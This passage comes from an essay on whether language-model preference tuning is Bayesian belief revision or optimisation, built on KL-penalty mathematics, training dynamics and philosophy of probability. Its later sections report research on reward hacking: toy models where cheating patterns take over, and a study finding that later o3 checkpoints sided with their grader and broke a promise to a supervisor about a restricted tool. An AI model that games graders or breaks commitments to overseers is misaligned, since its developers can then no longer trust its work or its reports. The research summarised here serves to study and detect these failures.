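They also prove that, among characters tied for the highest reward, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. For two such characters with weights w₁ and w₂ and common expected reward r*, the logarithm of w₁/w₂ grows at the rate

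(w₁ − w₂) × (r* − average reward),

which is positive as long as w₁ is larger and some other character earns less. The model samples the more common character more often, so that character collects more of the reinforcement.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the alignment research group Geodesic, applies the result to motives. It considers an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought that succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere, and a third pattern that mostly fails. Suppose their starting probabilities are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Conditioning on success would leave the aligned pattern ahead by 3 to 2, but under the gradient dynamics its lead grows to about 12 to 1 by the time the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the first two starting probabilities were swapped, the misaligned pattern would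 have the same lead, and the record of rewards during training would be identical. Geodesic also simulates training on small random batches, where chance early in training can decide between patterns that start out equally likely. Two runs from the same model on the same data can then produce different characters, which cannot happen to two Bayesians who share a prior and see the same evidence.

These toy results depend on the softmax weights and may not carry over to large networks. If similar results do hold there, a developer has reason to work on the prior before applying any reward. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data before tuning, so that the Assistant has better characters to draw on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that an output has some stated property.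 When β is 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, so the developer at least knows which condition she has asked for. But a person who can't tell sincere help from a good pretence will give both the same estimate.

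## The view that tuning is optimisation rather than belief revision

On the third view, preference tuning is optimisation, and nobody's beliefs about responses or characters change. A developer has a policy that produces text and a score for how much she likes each text, and she adjusts the policy to raise the score. She keeps the adjustment small because the score is imperfect. The exponential tilt solves this engineering problem, and it resembles Bayes's rule because she measures the size of the adjustment with a KL divergence.

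### Reward and evidence

Suppose two developers start from the same pretrained model and use the same β, but one rewards formal answers and the other rewards slang. Each exact optimum has the form of a posterior. The two tuned models differ widely, yet neither developer has made a mistake. If two Bayesians share a prior and end up far apart, they must have seen different evidence, and they should agree once they pool it. But each developer may know exactly what the other rewarded and still want something else, because a reward expresses what someone wants and is not evidence about what is true.

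If tuning revises a belief, that belief might be that the next response will be acceptable. But whether this is true depends on the policy itself. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 can be badly wrong, because the rain doesn't depend on her forecast. A model tuned to put 0.8 on acceptable answers will produce them 80 per cent of the time, and with a lower β it would put 0.9998 on them and produce them that often. Any probability that training arrives at is correct once the model has it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

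The usual defences of Bayes's rule treat probabilities as estimates. According to the coherence argument, someone who plans to respond to evidence other than by conditioning will accept a series of bets that each look fair to her at the time but together lose money whatever happens. According to the accuracy argument, conditioning is the plan with the lowest expected error, judged by the reasoner's own prior. Neither argument obviously applies to a distribution over actions. A goalkeeper who dives left 60 per cent of the time has a policy, and it would be odd to ask whether 60 per cent was accurate or whether he would bet at those odds. Bissiri and colleagues require a weaker form of coherence, only that two updates in turn give the same result as one joint update, which an engineer might also want for convenience.

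Developers also treat β as a setting to try at several values, whereas in a Bayesian update the likelihood determines the weight of the evidence. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 in one series of runs. If the reward were evidence, the exact updates for those values would multiply the odds on a correct answer by about 485 million, 22,000, 28 and 2.7, even though the program that checked the answers was equally reliable in every run.

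A defender of the Bayesian reading can say that β expresses how far the developer trusts the reward. That makes sense for a reward model fitted to human judgements, where a higher β guards against the model's errors. The explanation works less well when the reward comes from a checker that is never wrong, because a Bayesian would then let β go to zero.

A better defence of the belief-revision view is that the evidence enters one step earlier, when the reward model is fitted. There the comparisons are the data, the labellers' taste is the unknown, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies a real likelihood. Someone who sees tuning as optimisation can accept this and reply that the developer first learns what people want and then trains a policy to supply it. But these two steps are less separate than they look. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that if reward models and policies can express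 the same range of functions, and optimisation is exact, then fitting a reward model and optimising against it yields the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Under those conditions the whole of tuning is statistical estimation, though the version of the theorem with a reference model also requires that the network can represent the best policies.

The same paper found that practice departs from the theorem. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise posts and measured how often GPT-4o preferred their summaries to human ones. After direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries 49.7 per cent of the time. A second pass over the same data raised this to 52.2 per cent. The researchers then returned to the model from the first pass, sampled new summaries from it,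 and trained it on a reward model's ranking of them, which raised its score from 49.7 to 59.3 per cent. The reward model had learned from the same comparisons, so this stage added no human judgements.

Evidence therefore can't explain the extra gain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that the gain arises in tasks where judging an output is easier than producing one. In these tasks, a simple reward model is easy to learn from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. A Bayesian can reply that computing a posterior takes work too, and that a reasoner who thinks longer about old evidence may well improve her conclusions. That is fair, but it still means that the search explains much of the gain, which supports the optimisation view.

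### Whether the best policy is random

Korbak and colleagues' argument against distribution collapse drew opposite replies from other alignment researchers. One agreed that choosing a target and approximating it are separate tasks, but denied that the target should usually be random. This researcher argued that a model should give the answer that looks best given what it knows, and that no randomly chosen alternative improves on that.

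Randomness can help when a user samples several times and the model can't see its earlier attempts. Suppose a bug has a 60 per cent chance of having one cause and a 40 per cent chance of having another, and each attempt can fix only one of them. With a single attempt, always treating the likelier cause succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while choosing between the causes in proportion to their probabilities succeeds 52 per cent of the time. With two independent attempts, the first policy's success rate stays at 60 per cent, while the random policy's rises to 76 per cent. But a model rewarded for the pair of attempts would treat one cause and then the other, and always succeed. The researcher advised putting the desired variety into the reward in this way. Staying close to web text is then a stopgap, useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its change enough for the reward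 model to stay reliable.

The opposing reply was that it is very important for tuning to correspond to some conditional of the original policy. People may never be able to give good feedback on whether a complicated answer is true. If so, hard optimisation will find answers that only look true, and staying close to existing data is one of the few protections available. A developer may also want a good predictor of the world more than an agent. In that case, the KL term allows the feedback to pick out one conditional of that predictor.

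Both sides accept the formula for the optimum but disagree about whether the pretrained distribution is worth preserving for its own sake, which depends on what the developer is trying to build. For a developer building the kind of predictor Hubinger and colleagues describe, the Bayesian reading states a design goal. Such a developer has good reason to want tuning to be conditioning, but this doesn't show that tuning is in fact conditioning.

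Optimisation and belief revision differ more clearly when a model acts in an environment, for example by using a search engine. Suppose an agent answers from memory 90 per cent of the time and is then right one time in ten. The rest of the time it looks the answer up and is right nine times in ten. Conditioning on a right answer gives each method a probability of 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The tuning objective depends on each method's expected reward, and at β = 0.1 its optimum is to look the answer up 99.7 per cent of the time. With a fixed score for each response, lowering β brought the optimum closer to conditioning on success. Here, lowering β further moves the optimum away from it, because half of the pretrained agent's successes were lucky guesses from memory, which conditioning retains even though looking the answer up has a higher expected reward.

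A defender can restore the match by conditioning on a different event whose probability for each method is proportional to exp(expected reward/β). But that event is no longer "the answer was right", and it is hard to describe without referring to the reward.

### Conditioning on a rating

A developer can condition a model on human ratings without reinforcement learning. She collects ratings of texts, puts each rating at the front of its text, and trains the model to predict the next token as usual. When using the model, she prompts it with a high rating. This is close to the method that did best in Korbak's thesis.

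A model conditioned on high ratings imitates the range of text that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning trains something more like an agent that steers a text toward whatever gets the highest reward. Conditioning keeps the variety among texts with the chosen rating, while tuning with a small divergence penalty removes any variation that affects the reward.

Conditioning also lets the developer target a score that is high but not extreme. Suppose, with invented figures, that 94.9 per cent of a pretrained model's responses would score 5, 5 per cent would score 8, and 0.1 per cent would score 10 by exploiting a weakness in the raters. Conditioning on a score of 8 gives only responses that score 8. An exponential tilt at β = 1 raises the share of 8s to 48 per cent but leaves 45 per cent of responses at 5. At β = 0.5, only 2 per cent of responses score 5, but 51 per cent are exploits. No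 value of β removes the mediocre responses without making the exploits more likely.

Conditioning also has drawbacks. Learning a whole conditional distribution is harder than finding some responses that score well, and performance tends to be lower. Conditioning on a more extreme score brings the exploits back, because the highest-scoring responses are the problem, however one finds them. And for a system that chooses actions in the physical world, faithfully reproducing the range of typical behaviour may not be very useful.

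Korbak and colleagues could accept most of this. Their framework allows any target distribution, including one conditioned on a middling score, so the example supports choosing the target carefully. But it does count against describing ordinary RLHF as conditioning on good ratings.

### Training as a path

The exact optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion, but actual training follows a path and ends when the developer stops it. The simplest case to analyse is tabular, where each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the probabilities are the softmax of the logits.

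One way to train such a policy is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution instead of by how much it changes the parameters. With no penalty at all, the probabilities then change at the rate

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In their use, π(y) is a type's share of a population and r(y) is its growth rate. The equation makes the logarithm of the ratio between any two responses change at a constant rate, equal to the difference between their rewards. At time t the distribution is therefore

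π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(t × r(y)),

which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. So a developer who trains without a penalty and stops at time t gets exactly what she would have got from the penalised objective with β = 1/t. In the Paris example, stopping at t = 2.77 gives acceptable answers a probability of 0.80, and stopping at t = 10 gives them 0.9998. The result also holds for finite steps, where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

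If the developer keeps the penalty, the natural gradient follows the same path but slows down. The strength of the tilt at time t is (1 − exp(−βt))/β, which starts close to t and levels off at 1/β. With β at about 0.36, the probability of an acceptable answer is 0.59 at t = 2.77 and then rises toward 0.80.

Both sides can use this result. For the Bayesian, it shows that the conditioning description doesn't depend on a penalty in the code, since unpenalised training passes through a series of posteriors and the developer picks one by stopping. Those who see tuning as optimisation can reply that competing strains of bacteria in a flask follow the same equation, with starting shares in place of the prior and growth rates in place of the reward, and nobody thinks the flask is revising its beliefs. A process can have the form of Bayes's rule even if nothing in it represents a proposition.

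Standard implementations mostly use the ordinary gradient, which follows a different path. Each logit changes at the rate π(y) × (r(y) − average reward), which includes an extra factor of the response's own probability. The table compares the two paths when acceptable answers reach 80 per cent.

| Policy | A1 | A2 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Natural gradient (the exact tilt) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
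| Ordinary gradient | 0.746 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.091 |

The acceptable answers A1 and A2 receive the same reward, but under the ordinary gradient A2 gains almost no probability. A1 goes from three times as probable as A2 to 14 times, and to about 112 times by the time 99 per cent of answers are acceptable. This breaks rigidity and makes the policy diverge from the original more than necessary. The policy in the last row has a divergence of 0.93, where 0.83 would have been enough. The same effect makes the more common bad answer, U1, lose probability faster than U2.

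The Bayesian's best reply is to restore the penalty. In the tabular case, π* is the only distribution with no zero probabilities at which the penalised gradient vanishes, so training with the ordinary gradient also converges to π* if it lasts long enough. The path training takes affects the result when the developer stops early or sets β to zero.

In a neural network, an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this effect in training on checkable answers. The change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability multiplied by a sum over all the responses the model might sample. Each response in the sum contributes according to its own probability, its advantage over the average, and a coefficient for how strongly an update on it affects the first response. If reinforcing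 "The capital of France is Paris" also makes "Paris. It lies on the Seine" more likely, the rarer answer may keep pace with the more common one. The size of this effect depends on the network, and the coefficients need not reproduce the replicator equation. The paper focuses on the opposite outcome, in which a model loses most of its strategies.

### What developers do with the penalty

Even a penalty that works as intended restrains a policy only relative to some reference. Developers who tune in rounds may reset that reference to the latest model each round. If the reward is unchanged, this is the double counting that raised acceptable answers from 0.8 to 0.985 in the Paris example. Since n rounds at β amount to one round at β/n, the policy can eventually move any distance, and the penalty affects how fast it moves but no longer where it ends up. A defender can reply that a new round usually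 brings new comparisons, but this doesn't cover rounds that reuse an old reward model or the same checker.

Current pipelines are also hard to describe as one update from one prior. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) reports that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance, with around a million environments and large runs that occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. In several recent recipes, developers train a set of specialist models and then distil them into a single model. Reasoning traces enter training so early that Lambert thinks it is unclear whether a true base model, with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists. A Bayesian can treat the model at the start of each stage as the prior for that stage, but that prior already reflects a good deal of optimisation.

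Training code only estimates the divergence in the penalty term, using sampled tokens. If ρ is the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the current model's, the simplest estimator, K1, is −log ρ. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right divergence on average.

A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each sample and which samples are drawn. Adding the estimate to the loss accounts only for the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient and adding it to the loss gives only noise. K3 gives a biased gradient either way.

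Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these results for training on freshly sampled responses.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

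The unbiased arrangement produced better models, on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training domain. InstructGPT's method also put the penalty in the reward. But GRPO, one of the most popular algorithms for training reasoning models, made the arrangement in the last row of the table common practice.

That choice alters the target as well as adding error. If each response is a single token, the gradient of K3 in the loss is exactly the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the measure that left Judy Benjamin's probability of being in Blue at 1/2. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the optimum is then

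π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal reward still keep their proportions, so this is still a Jeffrey update on the classes of equal reward. But it isn't an exponential tilt. At β = 0.1, acceptable answers in the Paris example reach 0.92, compared with 0.9998 for the exact tilt.

Under the reversed penalty, the reward also stops acting as soft evidence of a fixed strength. With β at about 0.36, the exact tilt multiplies the odds on an acceptable answer by 16 at any prior probability, while the reversed penalty multiplies them by 11 if the prior probability is 0.2 and by 38 if it is 0.05. To describe this as learning from a checker, a Bayesian would have to say that the checker is more reliable on harder prompts, so it would be simpler to describe the reversed penalty as a different regulariser.

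Some researchers think the KL penalty is dispensable because, with careful settings, PPO's limit on each step can control the overall rate of change by itself. On this view, many methods would work, provided that they raise the reward reasonably well and keep the policy from changing too fast. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can also keep learning stable in asynchronous training, where the samples come from an older version of the policy. These are engineering reasons and don't involve a posterior. A defender of the belief-revision view can reply that a person's reason for including a term doesn't determine what the term does. But if the penalty is biased or missing, the conditioning description has to rest on early stopping, and the ordinary gradient with early stopping doesn't reach the exact tilt.

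### Selection instead of inference

Several accounts from 2026 describe a training run by the traits it makes more common rather than by a target. Their unit is often the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes this definition from the behavioral selection model. Patterns that lead to rewarded actions gain influence, and others lose it.

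Under the replicator equation, the share of responses with a trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. In the Paris example, 35 per cent of answers are initially short, 20 per cent are acceptable, and 5 per cent are both. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.35 × 0.20, or −0.02, so short answers become rarer although nobody rewarded length. By the time 80 per cent of answers are acceptable, only 27.5 per cent are short. Correlation with reward is therefore enough to explain why unrewarded traits spread, without assuming, as in the persona account, that they spread because of what they imply about character.

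Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant however improbable it is at the start. When initial probability and training diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where this reasoning becomes dominant and those where it does not is close to a straight line.

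The toy models from Geodesic also cover patterns that earn different rewards. One pattern completes tasks faithfully but succeeds on only 80 per cent of them, and another cheats and always earns the reward. If the two start out equally likely, training leads to cheating. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns the faithful pattern first but switches to cheating with enough further training. In simulations with small batches of samples, starting with cheating rare gives less protection, because an early run of luck can establish the cheating pattern.

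A defender of the Bayesian view can point out that the exact tilt has the same turning point. Suppose the faithful pattern starts with probability 0.09, the cheating one with 0.01, and a pattern that always fails with 0.90. At β = 0.2 the tilt gives the faithful pattern 0.67 and the cheating one 0.20, but at β = 0.05 these become 0.14 and 0.86. So a model that learns to cheat late in training is no evidence against the Bayesian description. However, the tilt can't reproduce the dependence on luck, or the growing lead of one pattern over another that earns the same reward.

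The two approaches also overlap in what they recommend. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward can only evaluate the motivations that a model happens to explore, so developers should influence which ones it explores. Marks and colleagues want to add admirable AI characters to the training data, which might well be the same intervention, though they would call it improving the prior.

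### The reward-seeking study

If tuning is optimisation, it may produce a model that pursues the reward itself. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

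Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain Python construction, the list comprehension, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The design needs this conflict because, in early trials with a single authority, models inferred that other authorities must want the same thing, so compliance with the grader could have been an attempt to please the user. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so they contain no AI behaviour for the model to imitate.

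To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, and 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, notes that Redwood had judged this model to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

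They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. Contrasts between other authorities, such as users versus a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could finish the task only by using it.

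| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results are hard to explain if tuning only revises beliefs. Both versions of o3 learned the same claims about the grader from the same kind of documents, but those claims affected the late version's behaviour far more. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed what the model does with a belief, which is a change of policy in the ordinary sense.

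The documents may also have had a stronger effect on the late version, though a generally stronger effect should have widened the contrasts between other authorities too. Højmark and colleagues say they can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. They also suspect that all the honesty documents made promise-keeping more salient, since both sets cut the early version's rate of broken promises well below its original level. And because the run was not preference tuning, it shows what strong optimisation can do to a language model, but not whether a lighter stage with a KL penalty does the same.

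Someone who favours the persona account could reply that the rise during training is a posterior shifting toward a different character. Wherever the grader is flawed, a character who cares about the grader earns slightly more reward than a sincere one, and small differences accumulate. If the first character always passes and the sincere one passes 99 per cent of the time, conditioning on 1,000 passes raises the odds in favour of the first from 1:1,000 to about 23:1. This explanation fits the trend, but it relies on graders being wrong often enough, and the study didn't measure how often they were.

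In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but did not find the effect. If diverse training favours reward-seeking, as Apollo Research and *Physics of RL* suggest, a narrower training run might explain the difference. But o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many other ways, so a proper test would need to vary the diversity of training within a single model.

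## Whether the conditioning description could be false

Defenders of the Bayesian reading have so far reconciled almost every result with it, including o3's growing tendency to side with its grader. A description that fits every outcome explains little, so it matters which changes to a language model, if any, could not count as conditioning. In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) established which changes to a probability distribution can count as conditioning, and almost all of them can.

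### Conditioning in a larger space

In the Paris example, the four answers start with probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30. Jeffrey's rule updates these probabilities while keeping all four answers possible, which conditioning on a set of answers can't do. But we can do this by adding detail to the space of possibilities and conditioning on an event in the more detailed space.

Let P be the old distribution over responses and P′ the new one. P′ comes from P by conditioning if there is a richer space, with a distribution Q, in which each response y corresponds to an event E_y with Q(E_y) = P(y), and some event E of positive probability gives Q(E_y | E) = P′(y) for every y. By Theorem 2.1, such a space exists exactly when the density ratio is bounded, meaning that some finite B satisfies P′(y) ≤ B × P(y) for every y. Philosophers call this construction superconditioning.

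One half of the proof follows from the fact that E_y and E together can't be more probable than E_y alone. This gives P(y) ≥ Q(E) × P′(y), so no density ratio P′(y)/P(y) exceeds 1/Q(E).

The other half follows from rejection sampling. A sampler draws y from P and accepts it with probability P′(y) / (B × P(y)), which is at most 1 because of the bound. The probability of drawing y and accepting it is therefore P′(y)/B. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance probability of 1/B, so an accepted response has distribution P′. The conditioning event E is that the sampler accepted the response.

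For the Jeffrey update in the Paris example, the largest ratio is 4, so the event has probability 1/4. The sampler is then the same as the filter in Korbak and colleagues' account, which keeps one in 16 of the unacceptable answers. Their filter discards answers based on a reward, but the theorem doesn't require one, and it also covers changes that nobody would call learning.

| New distribution | A1 | A2 | U1 | U2 | Largest ratio | Probability of the event |
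|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, target 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The revision that broke rigidity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Ordinary gradient, stopped early | 0.746 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.091 | 4.97 | 0.20 |
| Training for rudeness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.23 | 0.31 |

The last row describes a model trained to reply "Look it up yourself" nearly every time. It counts as the original model conditioned on an event, and that event is the most probable of the four.

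With finitely many responses, tuning can be described as conditioning on an event unless it gives positive probability to a response that had none. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so if responses have a maximum length, every tuned model fits this description. Without a maximum, some tuned models don't. Suppose a pretrained model ends its response after each token with probability 0.01, and tuning halves that to 0.005. The density ratio is about 77 for a response of 1,000 tokens and grows without limit as responses get longer, so conditioning on a single event can't produce the tuned model. It would be strange if the Bayesian reading of tuning failed only for models with no maximum response length.

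### How improbable the event becomes

The conditioning event can't be more probable than 1/B, and B can be very large for long responses. If tuning raises the log probability of each token in a 500-token response by an average of 0.1, the log density ratio is 50 nats, so the event's probability is at most exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²². A developer who sampled a million responses a second from the pretrained model would wait about 160 million years for one the filter accepted. The description is still true, but nobody could use it to produce the tuned model's output.

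A measured KL divergence sets the same sort of limit. It is an average log ratio, so it can't exceed log B, and a divergence of 50 nats also means that the conditioning event has a probability of at most 2 in 10²².

The event also has no independent content. Its acceptance probabilities come from P′, so we have to know the tuned model before we can state what it supposedly learned. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks whether the construction is too permissive and concedes that its events may be "mere mathematical artifacts". He treats the existence of a suitable space as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning.

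Huttegger also proves a more demanding result about all the distributions a reasoner might end up with, not just the one she does. The whole set can come from conditioning on a partition exactly when the prior is an average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the events in the partition.

Tuning can fail this test. Suppose a pretrained model is formal half the time, and the developer thinks her labellers are equally likely to prefer formality or slang. If tuning would make the model 90 per cent formal in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, the average is 50 per cent, which matches the starting rate. In the Paris example, acceptability starts at 0.2. If the developer expects tuning to raise it above 0.6 whatever comparisons the labellers supply, no assignment of probabilities to the outcomes can make them average 0.2. A defender of the conditioning description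 can add a hypothetical group of labellers who like snubs, but the developer gave that group no probability when she planned the work. Her plan therefore fails the test even if each tuning run, taken alone, can be described as conditioning.

### Jeffrey's rule after the fact

Theorem 2.2 gives a result for Jeffrey's rule analogous to Theorem 2.1's result for conditioning. If any two distributions give positive probability to the same responses, we can group the responses by their ratio of new to old probability. Within each group, every probability changes by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same and rigidity holds. The new distribution is therefore a Jeffrey update of the old one on these groups. No coarser partition would work, because the proportions within a cell stay the same only if all its responses have the same ratio.

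The ordinary-gradient policy in the table has four different ratios, so each answer is its own class. Rigidity therefore restricts nothing, and the update just assigns four new probabilities. Two long responses from a real model will hardly ever have exactly the same ratio, so almost every response will be its own class there too.

This differs from the earlier finding that the exact optimum is a Jeffrey update on classes of equal reward. The reward determines those classes before training begins, and training might change the relative probabilities of responses within a class. Classes of equal density ratio are defined using the tuned model itself, so the relative probabilities within them can't change.

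### Treating a constraint as evidence

A dispute in the 1970s concerned whether minimum-divergence updating could be conditioning on something less artificial, the constraint itself. Friedman and Shimony (1971) criticised E. T. Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule, which amounts to minimising KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Friedman (1973) restated and defended their argument in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*.

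In the smallest case, a quantity is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3. If new information sets its expected value at 2.5, the distribution closest to the original gives these values probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. An expected value of 1.5 gives the same numbers in reverse order. Either way, the probability of 2 falls from 0.333 to 0.268, and it falls for every other expected value except 2, which changes nothing. But if the new information is a proposition on which a Bayesian conditions, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards. Since the probability of 2 can only fall or stay at 1/3, this holds only if she is already certain that the new information will set the expected value at 2.

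The same thing happens in tuning. The exact tilt multiplies the probability of a response whose reward equals the reference average, r̄, by

1 / (expected value of exp((r − r̄)/β) under the reference).

Unless all rewards are equal, the denominator is greater than 1 by Jensen's inequality, so a response of exactly average reward loses probability at every β. Someone who knew the reward function but not β therefore couldn't treat the developer's choice of β as evidence, unless she was certain in advance that tuning would change nothing.

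Friedman's critics argued that this certainty was harmless. Tribus and Motroni held that "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to favour any value" mean the same thing. Friedman replied that someone who says the first claims to have positive information, while someone who says the second claims to have none. Gage and Hestenes argued that the background knowledge already implies the middle expected value. Friedman answered that one can tentatively estimate the value at 2 without being certain that later evidence will leave the estimate there. He also considered a vaguer message that only places the expected value within an interval. The same difficulty arises, because the rule leaves the expected value unchanged if it already lies in the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearer end.

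Williams rejected the premise that the constraint is an event to which the old distribution gave a probability. He treated it as a restriction on the new distribution, which is therefore not a conditional of the old one, so the averaging requirement doesn't apply. This seems to me the right defence of minimum-divergence updating, but it doesn't help someone who wants to describe tuning as conditioning. If the rule is justified independently of conditioning, showing that tuning follows it doesn't establish that the model has learned anything.

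### Updating and supposing

The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to recover conditioning in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization* (1985) by moving to a space of many repeated outcomes. A theorem in Jan Van Campenhout and Thomas Cover's *Maximum entropy and conditional probability* (1981) shows why this can work. If we draw many independent values from one distribution and condition on their average, the distribution of any single draw approaches an exponential tilt of the original as the number of draws grows.

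Suppose several rolls of a fair die average 4.5. If there were two rolls, the first was equally likely to be a 3, 4, 5 or 6. With four rolls, the probabilities that the first was a 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 are 0.038, 0.075, 0.125, 0.188, 0.263 and 0.313. These are already close to the minimum-divergence answer, which runs from 0.054 for a 1 to 0.347 for a 6.

The tuned distribution can therefore be described as a conditional distribution in a second way, this time with a meaningful event. If we draw ten answers to the Paris question from the pretrained model and condition on exactly eight being acceptable, each answer on its own has exactly the distribution that Jeffrey's rule gives for a target of 0.8. But the probability of drawing such a batch is only about 7 in 100,000, and for a batch of 100 with 80 acceptable answers it is about 7 in 10³⁸.

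Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that the match holds only in a degenerate case. A reasoner who is sure that the die is fair and the rolls are independent is already almost certain that the long-run average will be 3.5, the certainty that Friedman and Shimony had derived. A less confident reasoner who saw an average of 4.5 would conclude that the die was loaded. Friedman had made a similar point about energy states. If some states come up more often in a long run of trials, they probably will in later trials too, so the trials aren't independent for someone who is still learning.

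This objection has less force for language models. Software draws each response from probabilities it has computed, so repeated samples are independent and their chances are known. But a developer changes the model to make good batches normal, rather than observing an improbably good batch and inferring something from it.

*Updating, supposing, and maxent* (Skyrms, 1987) distinguishes a rule for updating subjective probabilities from a rule for supposing, which goes from one chance distribution to another. Minimum divergence fails Skyrms's standards of coherence over time as a rule for updating, but it does well as a rule for supposing when the constraints are closed and convex. We can suppose that a die's average roll is 4.5 without any evidence that it is. A language model's output probabilities are chances in this sense, and the tuning objective selects a nearby chance distribution with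 a higher expected reward. Supposing therefore describes tuning better than updating does, although the developer then makes the supposition true.

Huttegger also discusses Skyrms's idea of an automaton whose probabilities shift in a way its engineer can't explain by conditioning, although at the level of its machine language it does condition on propositions. Superconditioning shows when such a machine is possible, but only examining the mechanism could show that a given network is one.

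### Naming the classes first

The claim that an update follows Jeffrey's rule can be false if someone names the classes before seeing the new probabilities. Diaconis and Zabell give an example with three trials, each scoring 0 or 1. A person who thinks that order doesn't matter, both before and after a new experience, must give 001, 010 and 100 equal probabilities both times. Her classes group the sequences by their number of ones, and rigidity follows from her judgement about order. If she ended up thinking 001 more likely than 100, her update would not be a Jeffrey update on those classes.

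For tuning, the obvious way to group responses into classes is by the reward used in training. With a pass/fail checker, an experimenter would fix the prompts, draw responses from the pretrained model, sort them by the checker's verdict and compute each response's density ratio. These ratios can be computed exactly because the pretrained and tuned models both assign a probability to any given text. At the exact optimum, the log ratios for a given prompt take only two values, 1/β apart.

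The KL divergence splits into a part between classes and a part within them, and the within-class part measures how badly rigidity fails. For the ordinary-gradient policy, that part is about 0.09 out of a total of 0.93, or 10 per cent. Under the exact tilt, the odds of passing are also multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every prompt, which a developer could check too.

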